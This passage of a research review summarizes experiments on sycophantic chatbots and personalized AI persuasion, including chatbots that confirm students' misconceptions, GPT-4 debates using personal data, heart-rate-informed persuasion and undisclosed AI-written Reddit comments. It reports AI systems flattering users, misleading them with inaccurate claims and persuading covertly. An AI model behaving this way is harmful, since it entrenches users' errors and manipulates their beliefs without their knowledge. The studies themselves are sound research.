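| Random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Numbers that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction about examples, but told to validate the participant | 11.8% |
| Numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

The ordinary model hindered people about as much as a model instructed to confirm their guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. More people left the random condition before the end, which could inflate its success rate. But even if everyone who left had failed, about a quarter of the people in that condition would still have found the rule.

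### Novices who followed bad advice

In the number puzzle, participants had little to go on except the chatbot's examples. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic task in *Invisible Saboteurs*. Twenty-four undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning tried to fix two faulty programs, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Each student used a chatbot that supported their misconceptions for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other.

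With the correcting chatbot, students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program's performance. With the agreeable one, they achieved 4.8%, which was not significantly better than leaving the program alone. Students asked mistaken questions and relied on the chatbot at similar rates in both conditions, but they spent 47.4% of their time following unhelpful advice from the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% for the correcting one. One student spent several turns trying to get irrelevant code to run, and later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

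Before and after each task, students rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program. The correcting chatbot shifted their confidence toward the right answers, especially where they had started out wrong, but the agreeable one did not. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the agreeable chatbot mainly left students too sure of their mistakes.

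Only seven of the 24 students described a difference related to agreement, and 12 noticed no difference. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Some thought the agreeable chatbot had done worse because they had asked it bad questions.

The study's design partly explains the size of the performance gap. Another model, which had the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. An ordinary chatbot would have to spot the mistakes itself, and would sometimes miss them. The researchers also encouraged students to start from their own theories, because pilot tests showed that the two chatbots behaved similarly when asked open questions such as "What is wrong with this code?" Users who ask open questions may therefore avoid some of the harm.

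### When people notice the agreement

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding that people trust agreeable models more. In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version told to agree with whatever they suggested. They had to consult the model on the first question, but consulting it on the other two was optional. In the ordinary group, 94% consulted the model and followed its answers throughout, compared with 58% in the sycophantic group.

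These figures don't measure how often people accepted wrong answers. If a chatbot always endorses your answer, you will give the same answer whether you follow it or ignore it, so the 58% mostly shows how many people kept consulting it. Carro rejected the work of 70 other participants, in some cases because the sycophantic model had malfunctioned and given accurate answers instead of agreeing, so the remaining participants saw unusually consistent flattery.

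People may penalise agreement they can recognise as false or insincere and reward agreement they can't check, which would reconcile the studies. Carro's ratings partly support this. Half of each group saw the correct answer after each question. In the sycophantic group, rated trust fell significantly among people who saw the answers (p = .0016) but not among those who didn't (p = .26).

However, many of the others had noticed the problem too. Sixteen of them consulted the sycophantic model throughout, and 15 of these said its answers were not reliable or accurate. Twelve blamed its habit of agreeing with them. The model agreed so excessively that people could recognise it without knowing the right answers.

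The explanation fits the results on personal conflicts and politics well. Nobody can look up who was right in a quarrel, and many of Cheng's participants described the approving model as objective, fair or honest. In the second experiment, approval influenced people more when they considered its source objective. Rathje's participants likewise saw no bias in the chatbots that agreed with them.

It fits *Invisible Saboteurs* less well. Most students didn't notice the agreement, and they neither penalised nor rewarded it. The chatbot that corrected them was more useful, and students felt they had improved their program more with it. This may have offset any pleasure in hearing that they were right.

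The task also matters. Agreement alone is no use to someone who asks when Napoleon died, but someone who has fallen out with a friend may want support as much as a verdict. The samples differed too. Most of Carro's participants had used language models a lot and could tell that this one was behaving oddly. Most of Bo's students were also regular users, but they didn't know enough about machine learning to recognise bad advice.

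*The Social Sycophancy Scale* links fawning to lower trust, which also supports the idea that people penalise flattery they notice. But the raters were reading other people's conversations, so they had less reason to enjoy the agreement than the person receiving it.

People can also prefer an agreeable chatbot when they compare it with alternatives. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. Some people may therefore recognise agreement and still want it, although three short turns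 with each chatbot gave them little chance to judge its advice.

People may reward an AI's agreement because they can't check whether its answer is right. A trial registered in May 2026 could test this explanation directly. In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) planned to show 800 Americans AI answers that were randomly right or wrong and randomly agreed or disagreed with their own. Some participants would learn the correct answer before rating the AI's answer, and others only afterwards. If the explanation is right, participants who already know the correct answer should rate wrong answers that agree with their own much lower than the other participants do.

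### Warning people about agreement

A warning would help if the only problem were that people fail to notice sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with the same approving version of GPT-4o. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".

This warning lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations, trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and the likelihood of returning by 0.15. It lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and raised their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.06, but neither change was significant. A banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect.

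The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. A drop of 0.08 is not much smaller than one of 0.11, and the confidence interval for the smaller drop extends to 0.19, beyond the 0.15 the researchers set as the smallest effect worth detecting. The safest conclusion is that the warning had small effects on trust and at most a small effect on judgment.

Warnings can work much better against a chatbot that argues for a position. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning reduced a persuasive model's effect on their political beliefs by 48%. A likely reason for the difference is that people can resist a persuader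 by keeping their own opinion, but have to question that opinion to resist a chatbot that agrees with them.

Training people to write better prompts may not be enough either. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items for surviving an emergency, first alone and then with GPT-4o. The more wrong items people had in their first list, the more wrong items the model recommended, and their final rankings were worse when it repeated their mistakes. Some participants then learned to leave their assumptions out of prompts and ask for criticism and evidence. After this training, the odds that the model would put a wrong item where the user had put it were 74% lower than with general training. But the model repeated wrong items about as often overall, and people's final rankings did not improve. Everyone had watched a video about sycophancy,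 so the study tested the extra training and not awareness alone.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates ideally rational users who suspect that a chatbot is sycophantic and estimate how much to discount its replies. Their suspicion helps, but they still generally spiral into false beliefs more often than users of a chatbot whose errors are unrelated to their views.

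### Three weeks of agreement

Most of these experiments lasted a single conversation, but the main study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, except for a control group that had none.

People still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to the chatbot, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the agreeable version than with the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). People using the agreeable version also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

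The neutral version provides the comparison that Cheng's experiments lacked. Users of the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. This supports the suspicion that criticism accounts for part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

The differences are small. The researchers also chose topics on which users were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so agreement may matter less in ordinary use. But these chatbots didn't retain information from earlier conversations, and one that did could have stronger effects over months.

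### Could feeling understood make people more open?

A reasonable argument for some agreeableness is that people may reveal more to a chatbot that seems to understand them, and take criticism from it more easily. In human relationships, feeling understood is associated with greater intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. Two students in Bo and colleagues' experiment said that a positive tone encouraged them to ask questions. One of them also rejected a direct, accurate correction from the less agreeable chatbot and rated that chatbot unreliable.

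The three-week study found no sign of this benefit. People felt more understood by the agreeable chatbot than by the neutral one, and the feeling grew over time, but their intellectual humility was no higher (*d* = 0.01). However, a chatbot told to support its users gives them little criticism to accept, so the study couldn't show whether feeling understood makes criticism easier to take. Researchers would need to test a chatbot that acknowledges a user's feelings and then disagrees with their conduct.

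People also don't seem to need agreement to feel understood. Users of the neutral chatbot felt more understood over the weeks too. In Bo's experiment, the correcting chatbot could correct students in a friendly way, as in "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions", and students enjoyed using it about as much as the one that told them they were right.

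## Persuasion tailored to the person

In most of the experiments on agreement, the chatbot took the user's side. A chatbot can also argue against the user's view with arguments tailored to that user. Researchers have tailored arguments using four kinds of information. The table shows how a model might use each kind with someone who distrusts nuclear power.

| What the model knows | How it might use the information |
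|---|---|
| **Demographic profile:** the user is a 34-year-old parent | It argues that pollution from coal harms children's lungs |
| **Personality:** the user worries easily | It describes the systems that keep a small fault from becoming a disaster |
| **Stated opinions:** the user has written that evacuations are their main concern | It discusses evacuations first and leaves out the cost of electricity |
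| **Signals during the conversation:** the user's heart rate jumps when the model mentions Chernobyl | It drops the example and continues in a calmer tone |

To test whether tailoring makes a model more persuasive, researchers need to compare a model that has information about the person with the same model without it. Some of the best-known results come from other comparisons.

### Debates with GPT-4

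Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people in the United States each debate either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes. The software assigned sides at random on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to make its arguments more convincing.

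Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers reversed the scores of those who had argued in favour, so that a higher score always meant more agreement with the opponent. For example, if someone argued for uniforms and their agreement fell from 4 to 3, their reversed score rose from 2 to 3.

GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. Each participant had only one opponent, so these are comparisons between different participants. The human opponent was more persuasive in the other 35.6%, which gives GPT-4 the following odds:

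0.644 / 0.356 = 1.81

Two equally persuasive opponents would have odds of 1, so this is the 81% increase in odds that the paper reports. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people. If 30% of those who debated a person agreed with their opponent afterward, an 81% increase in the odds would raise that share to about 44%.

In this comparison, GPT-4 had personal data and its human opponents did not, so the comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of using GPT-4. The other comparisons help to do so.

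| Comparison | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data, against people without data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without data, against people without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| People with data, against people without data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 with data, against GPT-4 without data | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% | 0.07 |

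These results don't establish that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive. GPT-4 significantly outperformed people only when it had the data (first two rows), but the difference between its results with and without the data was not significant (last row).

The original article gave a p-value of 0.04 for that test and concluded that tailoring had made GPT-4 more persuasive. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (September 2026) reported a calculation error, changed the figure to 0.07, and wrote that this comparison alone can't establish an advantage for personalization. Other papers still cite the study as evidence of such an advantage. For example, in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) list it among the studies in which personalized content beat generic content.

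After the correction, the best estimate is still that the data gave a sizeable benefit, but the experiment was too small to measure it precisely. Human debaters gained nothing from the data, though they had only a few minutes to read them and work them into their arguments.

The debate format also makes the results hard to apply to ordinary conversations. In every condition except GPT-4 with data, participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue, perhaps because their own arguments persuaded them. Their opponent therefore had to overcome the effect of those arguments, which a chatbot usually doesn't have to do.

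We also can't assume that models without personal data generally out-argue people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people (*g* = 0.02, on a scale similar to Cohen's *d*). Only one of the 12 comparisons, from Salvi's experiment, involved a personalized model. The results varied widely between studies, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average is a poor guide to current models.

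### Appeals written for the wrong person

Caffier and colleagues tested demographic tailoring in two American experiments. Participants saw six short fundraising posts for cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Each set of three contained a generic post, a post for the participant's own group (defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity) and a post for the opposite group. An older, religious, conservative man might see an appeal meant for a young, secular, liberal woman.

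In the first experiment, with 658 people, the correctly tailored posts did not raise significantly more than the generic ones, while the wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, participants gave an average of 13.7% of their bonus to a charity with a correctly tailored post, 11.1% to one with a generic post and 11.0% to one with a wrongly tailored post. The benefit of correct tailoring was statistically significant (*d* = 0.12), but it amounted to about a quarter of a cent.

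The gain in the second experiment may not be due to the language model. That experiment used the same GPT-4.5 posts as the first but new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. The difference between human and AI tailoring was not significant, so we can't tell which kind helped.

GPT-4.5's tailoring didn't make its posts seem more convincing. In the second experiment, participants rated the persuasiveness of its correctly tailored posts at 4.93 out of 7, its generic posts at 4.94, and its wrongly tailored posts at 4.55. Comparing only the correct and wrong versions would have shown a clear advantage for tailoring, but only because the wrong version scored badly. Castiello's comparison between a participant's own personality profile and its inverse has the same weakness.

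### A chatbot that mentions your job

A model can also keep its arguments the same and explain them with examples from the user's life. *Personalized to Persuade* tested this approach and found no effect on trust. It also measured persuasion. The 407 British participants read about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve this budget. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

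The assistant had the same counterarguments for everyone. For some participants, it introduced its explanation with a reference to their work, studies or hobbies and used analogies from that field. The researchers also varied its warmth by adding greetings, praise and emojis. They measured persuasion by how many points participants' confidence in the experts dropped on a scale from 0 to 100.

The plain assistant, with neither personal references nor added warmth, was the most persuasive. Adding either one alone reduced its effect by about 7 points. Adding both reduced it by 3.6 points, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = .285).

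One possible explanation is that the analogies diluted the argument, since they made each answer about 21 words longer but added nothing about the budget. The assistant also told people that it was basing its explanation on their background, which may have made them suspicious. The researchers suggest that personal references seem natural from a warm assistant but odd from a neutral one, which could explain why combining warmth with personal references worked better than either alone.

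These explanations are untested, and the separate effects of warmth and personal references are uncertain. Both effects were only just significant (p = .031 and p = .033) and smaller than the experiment could reliably detect. The safer conclusion is that the personal references gave the assistant no advantage over its plain version.

The additions also made no detectable difference to decisions. In each condition, between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The experiment had no group that decided twice without talking to the assistant, so some of these people may have changed their minds anyway. Even so, the assistant didn't seem to need information about people to influence them.

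### Messages for a personality type

According to *Personalized to Persuade*, Teeny and Matz (2024) recommend tailoring messages to personality traits and moral values instead of demographic facts. They reason that a message aimed at someone's age or job won't persuade them if they don't consider their age or job an important part of who they are.

Earlier experiments by Matz and colleagues (2024), described in *Tailored to you* (2026), support this view. The researchers used ChatGPT to match advertisements, political appeals and health messages to people's psychological profiles. People found the matched messages more persuasive than non-personalized ones, and the matched messages had more influence on how much people were willing to pay or donate. The effect on behaviour could be smaller, because people may not pay what they say they would.

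In the same year, Hackenburg and Margetts tested political messages that a language model had tailored to their readers. Caffier and colleagues cite this study among those that found no benefit from personalization. These early results left open whether tailoring fails in general or works only for some traits and topics.

### What 76,977 people showed

The largest test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), consisted of three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model that tried to change it. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

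The researchers used three methods to tailor the models' arguments:

- In the first experiment, they put the participant's initial rating and written explanation into the model's instructions.
- In the second, they trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal information. This included the participant's opinion and reasons, along with facts such as their age, education, party and trust in AI.
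- In the second and third, they used a separate reward model to predict which of 12 or 20 possible replies would be most persuasive. In half of the conversations, the reward model had the same kinds of personal information.

Across all three methods, personal information increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Models with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points relative to the control group, while models told to stress facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Changing the instruction therefore added 2.26 points, about five times the average gain from personal information.

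Hackenburg and colleagues also found that each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. By that estimate, knowing the user's opinions and background added about as much persuasion as one or two extra claims. But many of the extra claims were wrong. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to stress information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

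The experiments also tested moral reframing, a strategy close to what Teeny and Matz recommend. The model argues for its position by appealing to the listener's own moral values, for example by defending a climate policy to a conservative as patriotic. This was significantly less persuasive than the basic instruction, as was deep canvassing, in which the model draws out the user's views before arguing. These results count against the idea that tailoring to values is generally more effective, although a model that knew someone's measured values might do better than one that had to guess them.

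The small average effect is consistent with Salvi's results, where the confidence interval for the benefit of personal data runs from a slight loss to more than a doubling of the odds. The larger experiments narrow down the likely size of that benefit, at least for political conversations in the UK.

*Personalized to Persuade* describes another apparent benefit that disappeared in a direct test. In three experiments by Lin and colleagues (2025), chatbots tailored their political arguments to participants' stated preferences. When the researchers later compared the strategies the chatbots had used, personalization appeared the most effective. In a fourth experiment, they added a group whose chatbot did not personalize, and found no significant difference between the groups. A chatbot may personalize more when a conversation is already going well, so comparing strategies afterwards can overstate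 the effect of tailoring.

### Tailoring that happens in any conversation

The UK AI Security Institute helped to run Hackenburg's experiments, and its summary of them, *How do AI models persuade?*, contrasts the small effects of personalization with the larger effect of information. The contrast is accurate for the personal information the researchers added, but every model could also read and respond to what the user wrote. If a user wrote that their main worry about immigration was the cost of housing, a model in the non-personalized group could immediately discuss housing.

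The experiments therefore measured the benefit of knowing more about the user than the conversation revealed. Some of the added information would have come up anyway. In the first experiment, the added information was the person's opinion and their reasons for it, which people tend to give when someone argues with them. So tailoring as a whole could have a much larger effect than 0.43 points.

The researchers also compared conversations with 200-word messages that an AI had written in advance. Conversations were more persuasive by 2.94 points with GPT-4o and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5. If all of GPT-4o's advantage came from responding to individual users, this tailoring would add nearly seven times as much persuasion as the added information did. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which gave the models time to present more facts and kept people thinking about the issue for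 longer. Researchers could isolate the benefit of responding to the user by comparing an ordinary conversation with one in which the model delivers the same number of facts over the same number of turns from a fixed script.

### Reading the user's heart rate

A model could also respond to signals that users don't know they are giving. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each participant had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions on subjects such as education and social media.

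In two of the conversations, but not the other two, the model received figures showing how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied while they listened and replied. Participants wore the same headset throughout and learned only after the second conversation that the model could use these signals.

Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. The difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17) is large but imprecise, because there were only 24 participants.

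Perceived persuasiveness and attitude change were both higher when the chatbot had the signals, unlike in Eder's experiment. Over all four conversations, participants' opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position with the signals than without them (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved at least one point toward that position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

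The main problem is that in the sensing condition, the researchers gave the model instructions as well as signals, telling it to infer the participant's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply. In the other condition, they removed both. Instructions to attend to tone might make a model more persuasive even without data about the participant's heart.

A preliminary test gives some evidence against this explanation. Researchers judged whether replies had adapted to someone's emotions, without knowing which version they were reading. They saw signs of this in 99.6% of cases when the model had both the data and an instruction to use it, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, and 2.8% when it had only the data. The instruction alone didn't visibly change most replies. But the test measured whether replies seemed to adapt, not whether they suited the person's real emotions or persuaded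 anyone.

The model might have adapted just as visibly to random numbers. Researchers could test this by giving it the same instructions with signals recorded from somebody else. If it were equally persuasive, the benefit would come from how the instructions and numbers changed its style, not from adapting to the listener.

The chatbot made more direct statements and asked fewer questions when it had sensing. On average, 67.9% of its replies in a conversation with sensing contained a question mark, compared with 91.9% without sensing. This more direct manner may have made it sound more convincing regardless of what the participant was feeling.

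### Does an argument need to sound like its audience?

None of the experiments on tailoring isolates the effect of resembling the user, but some provide indirect evidence. Salvi and colleagues compared the language of GPT-4's arguments with and without personal data and found almost no difference in features such as pronouns, emotional tone and analytical wording. If the data made GPT-4 more persuasive, it was probably because GPT-4 chose different points to argue, as the researchers suspect. Human debaters appealed to similarity with their opponents more often than GPT-4 did, but were no more persuasive.

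Moral reframing is closer to mirroring, because the model adopts the listener's values while arguing for a conclusion they may reject. It performed poorly in Hackenburg's experiments, which suggests that sharing someone's values is not a reliable way to change their mind. But the model may leave out facts to make room for moral appeals, so the lack of information could explain the poor result.

Researchers at the University of Zurich compared personal tailoring with copying a community's style in an experiment. *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract, describes how they used AI-run accounts to comment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion for others to challenge and award a symbol called a delta to replies that change their view. The forum's users had not consented to the experiment, and the researchers never formally published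 the work.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the accounts commented on 1,061 posts, each randomly assigned to one of three conditions. The generic comments used only the text of the post. For the personalized comments, a model first inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. For the community-styled comments, the researchers trained a model on past comments that had earned deltas, to match how people on the forum write and argue.

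| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Personalized** | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| **Generic** | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| **Community-styled** | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| **Written by people** | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The personalized comments did only 1.2 points better than the generic ones. The analysis covers 478 posts, so if the three conditions were about equal in size, the margin of error for that difference is around eight points. The inferred profile may therefore have had no benefit or a fairly large one. As in Hackenburg's experiments, the generic comments responded to what the post's author had written, so they were already tailored to that person's stated opinion.

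The community-styled comments did about half as well as the generic ones, a gap just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. This doesn't show that copying the forum's style made the comments less persuasive, because the two sets came from different models. A specially trained version of GPT-4o wrote the community-styled comments, while a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic ones. The training may have changed the quality of the arguments as well as the style. The specially trained model also imitated the forum's successful commenters, not the person it was trying to persuade.

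The comparison with people is less informative than the sixfold gap suggests. For each AI comment, the system wrote 16 drafts and used another model to pick the best, while the human figure covers ordinary replies of every quality. The researchers also discarded more than half of the posts because they were later deleted, which could have distorted the results if deletions were more common after some types of comment than others.

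A chatbot's manner can also change how people feel about it without changing what they do. Wei and colleagues cite two recent studies of chatbots that asked for charitable donations. Varying the chatbots' emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their decisions to donate.

### Telling people about hidden tailoring

Wei's experiment suggests that people find a chatbot less convincing once they know it is using signals from their bodies. Before participants learned about the sensing, they rated conversations with it 1.42 points more persuasive than those without it. Afterward the difference was 0.33 points and no longer significant. Ratings also fell for the conversations without sensing, in which participants now wrongly believed that the chatbot could use their signals.

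However, the disclosure always came halfway through, because people can't forget what they have been told. By the third conversation, participants might have been tired or have noticed the chatbot's habits. Ratings dropped suddenly at the halfway point and had not been declining before it, which fits an effect of disclosure better than gradual fatigue. But two conversations on each side of the break are too few to be sure. In a better experiment, a random half of the participants would learn about the sensing at the start.

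Participants' opinions moved toward the chatbot about as much after the disclosure as before it. This resembles the result for warning labels on agreeable chatbots. But Wei's experiment had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a real drop in influence. Orchinik and Rand's warning, which did reduce a chatbot's influence, gave people something to look for in its arguments, whereas knowing that a chatbot has your heart rate doesn't help you identify which of its sentences to doubt.

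One of Wei's participants described this problem after the disclosure: "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that chatbots show when they are using sensor data to adapt a reply, and that they keep a record for independent auditors. Users should also be able to turn the adaptation off without losing the service. The off switch would have to remove both the data and the instructions to adapt, since a chatbot with only the instructions could still try to guess the user's mood.

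Personalization that users can see may also persuade them less. In *Personalized to Persuade*, an assistant that referred to participants' backgrounds was less persuasive than the plain version when it had no added warmth. These participants had been told in advance that the assistant would do this. Since nobody received the same tailoring without being told, the experiment can't show whether the disclosure caused the difference.

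Researchers can't test hidden tailoring without keeping something from participants, but they can limit the deception. Wei's participants had agreed to join a study, discussed everyday topics, could stop at any time and learned about the sensing before the session ended. The Reddit users did not know that they were in an experiment, that an AI had written the comments they were reading or that a model had inferred their ethnicity and politics from their old posts. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers planned to tell the community only after it ended. According to their abstract, no user ever raised the concern that an AI had written the comments.
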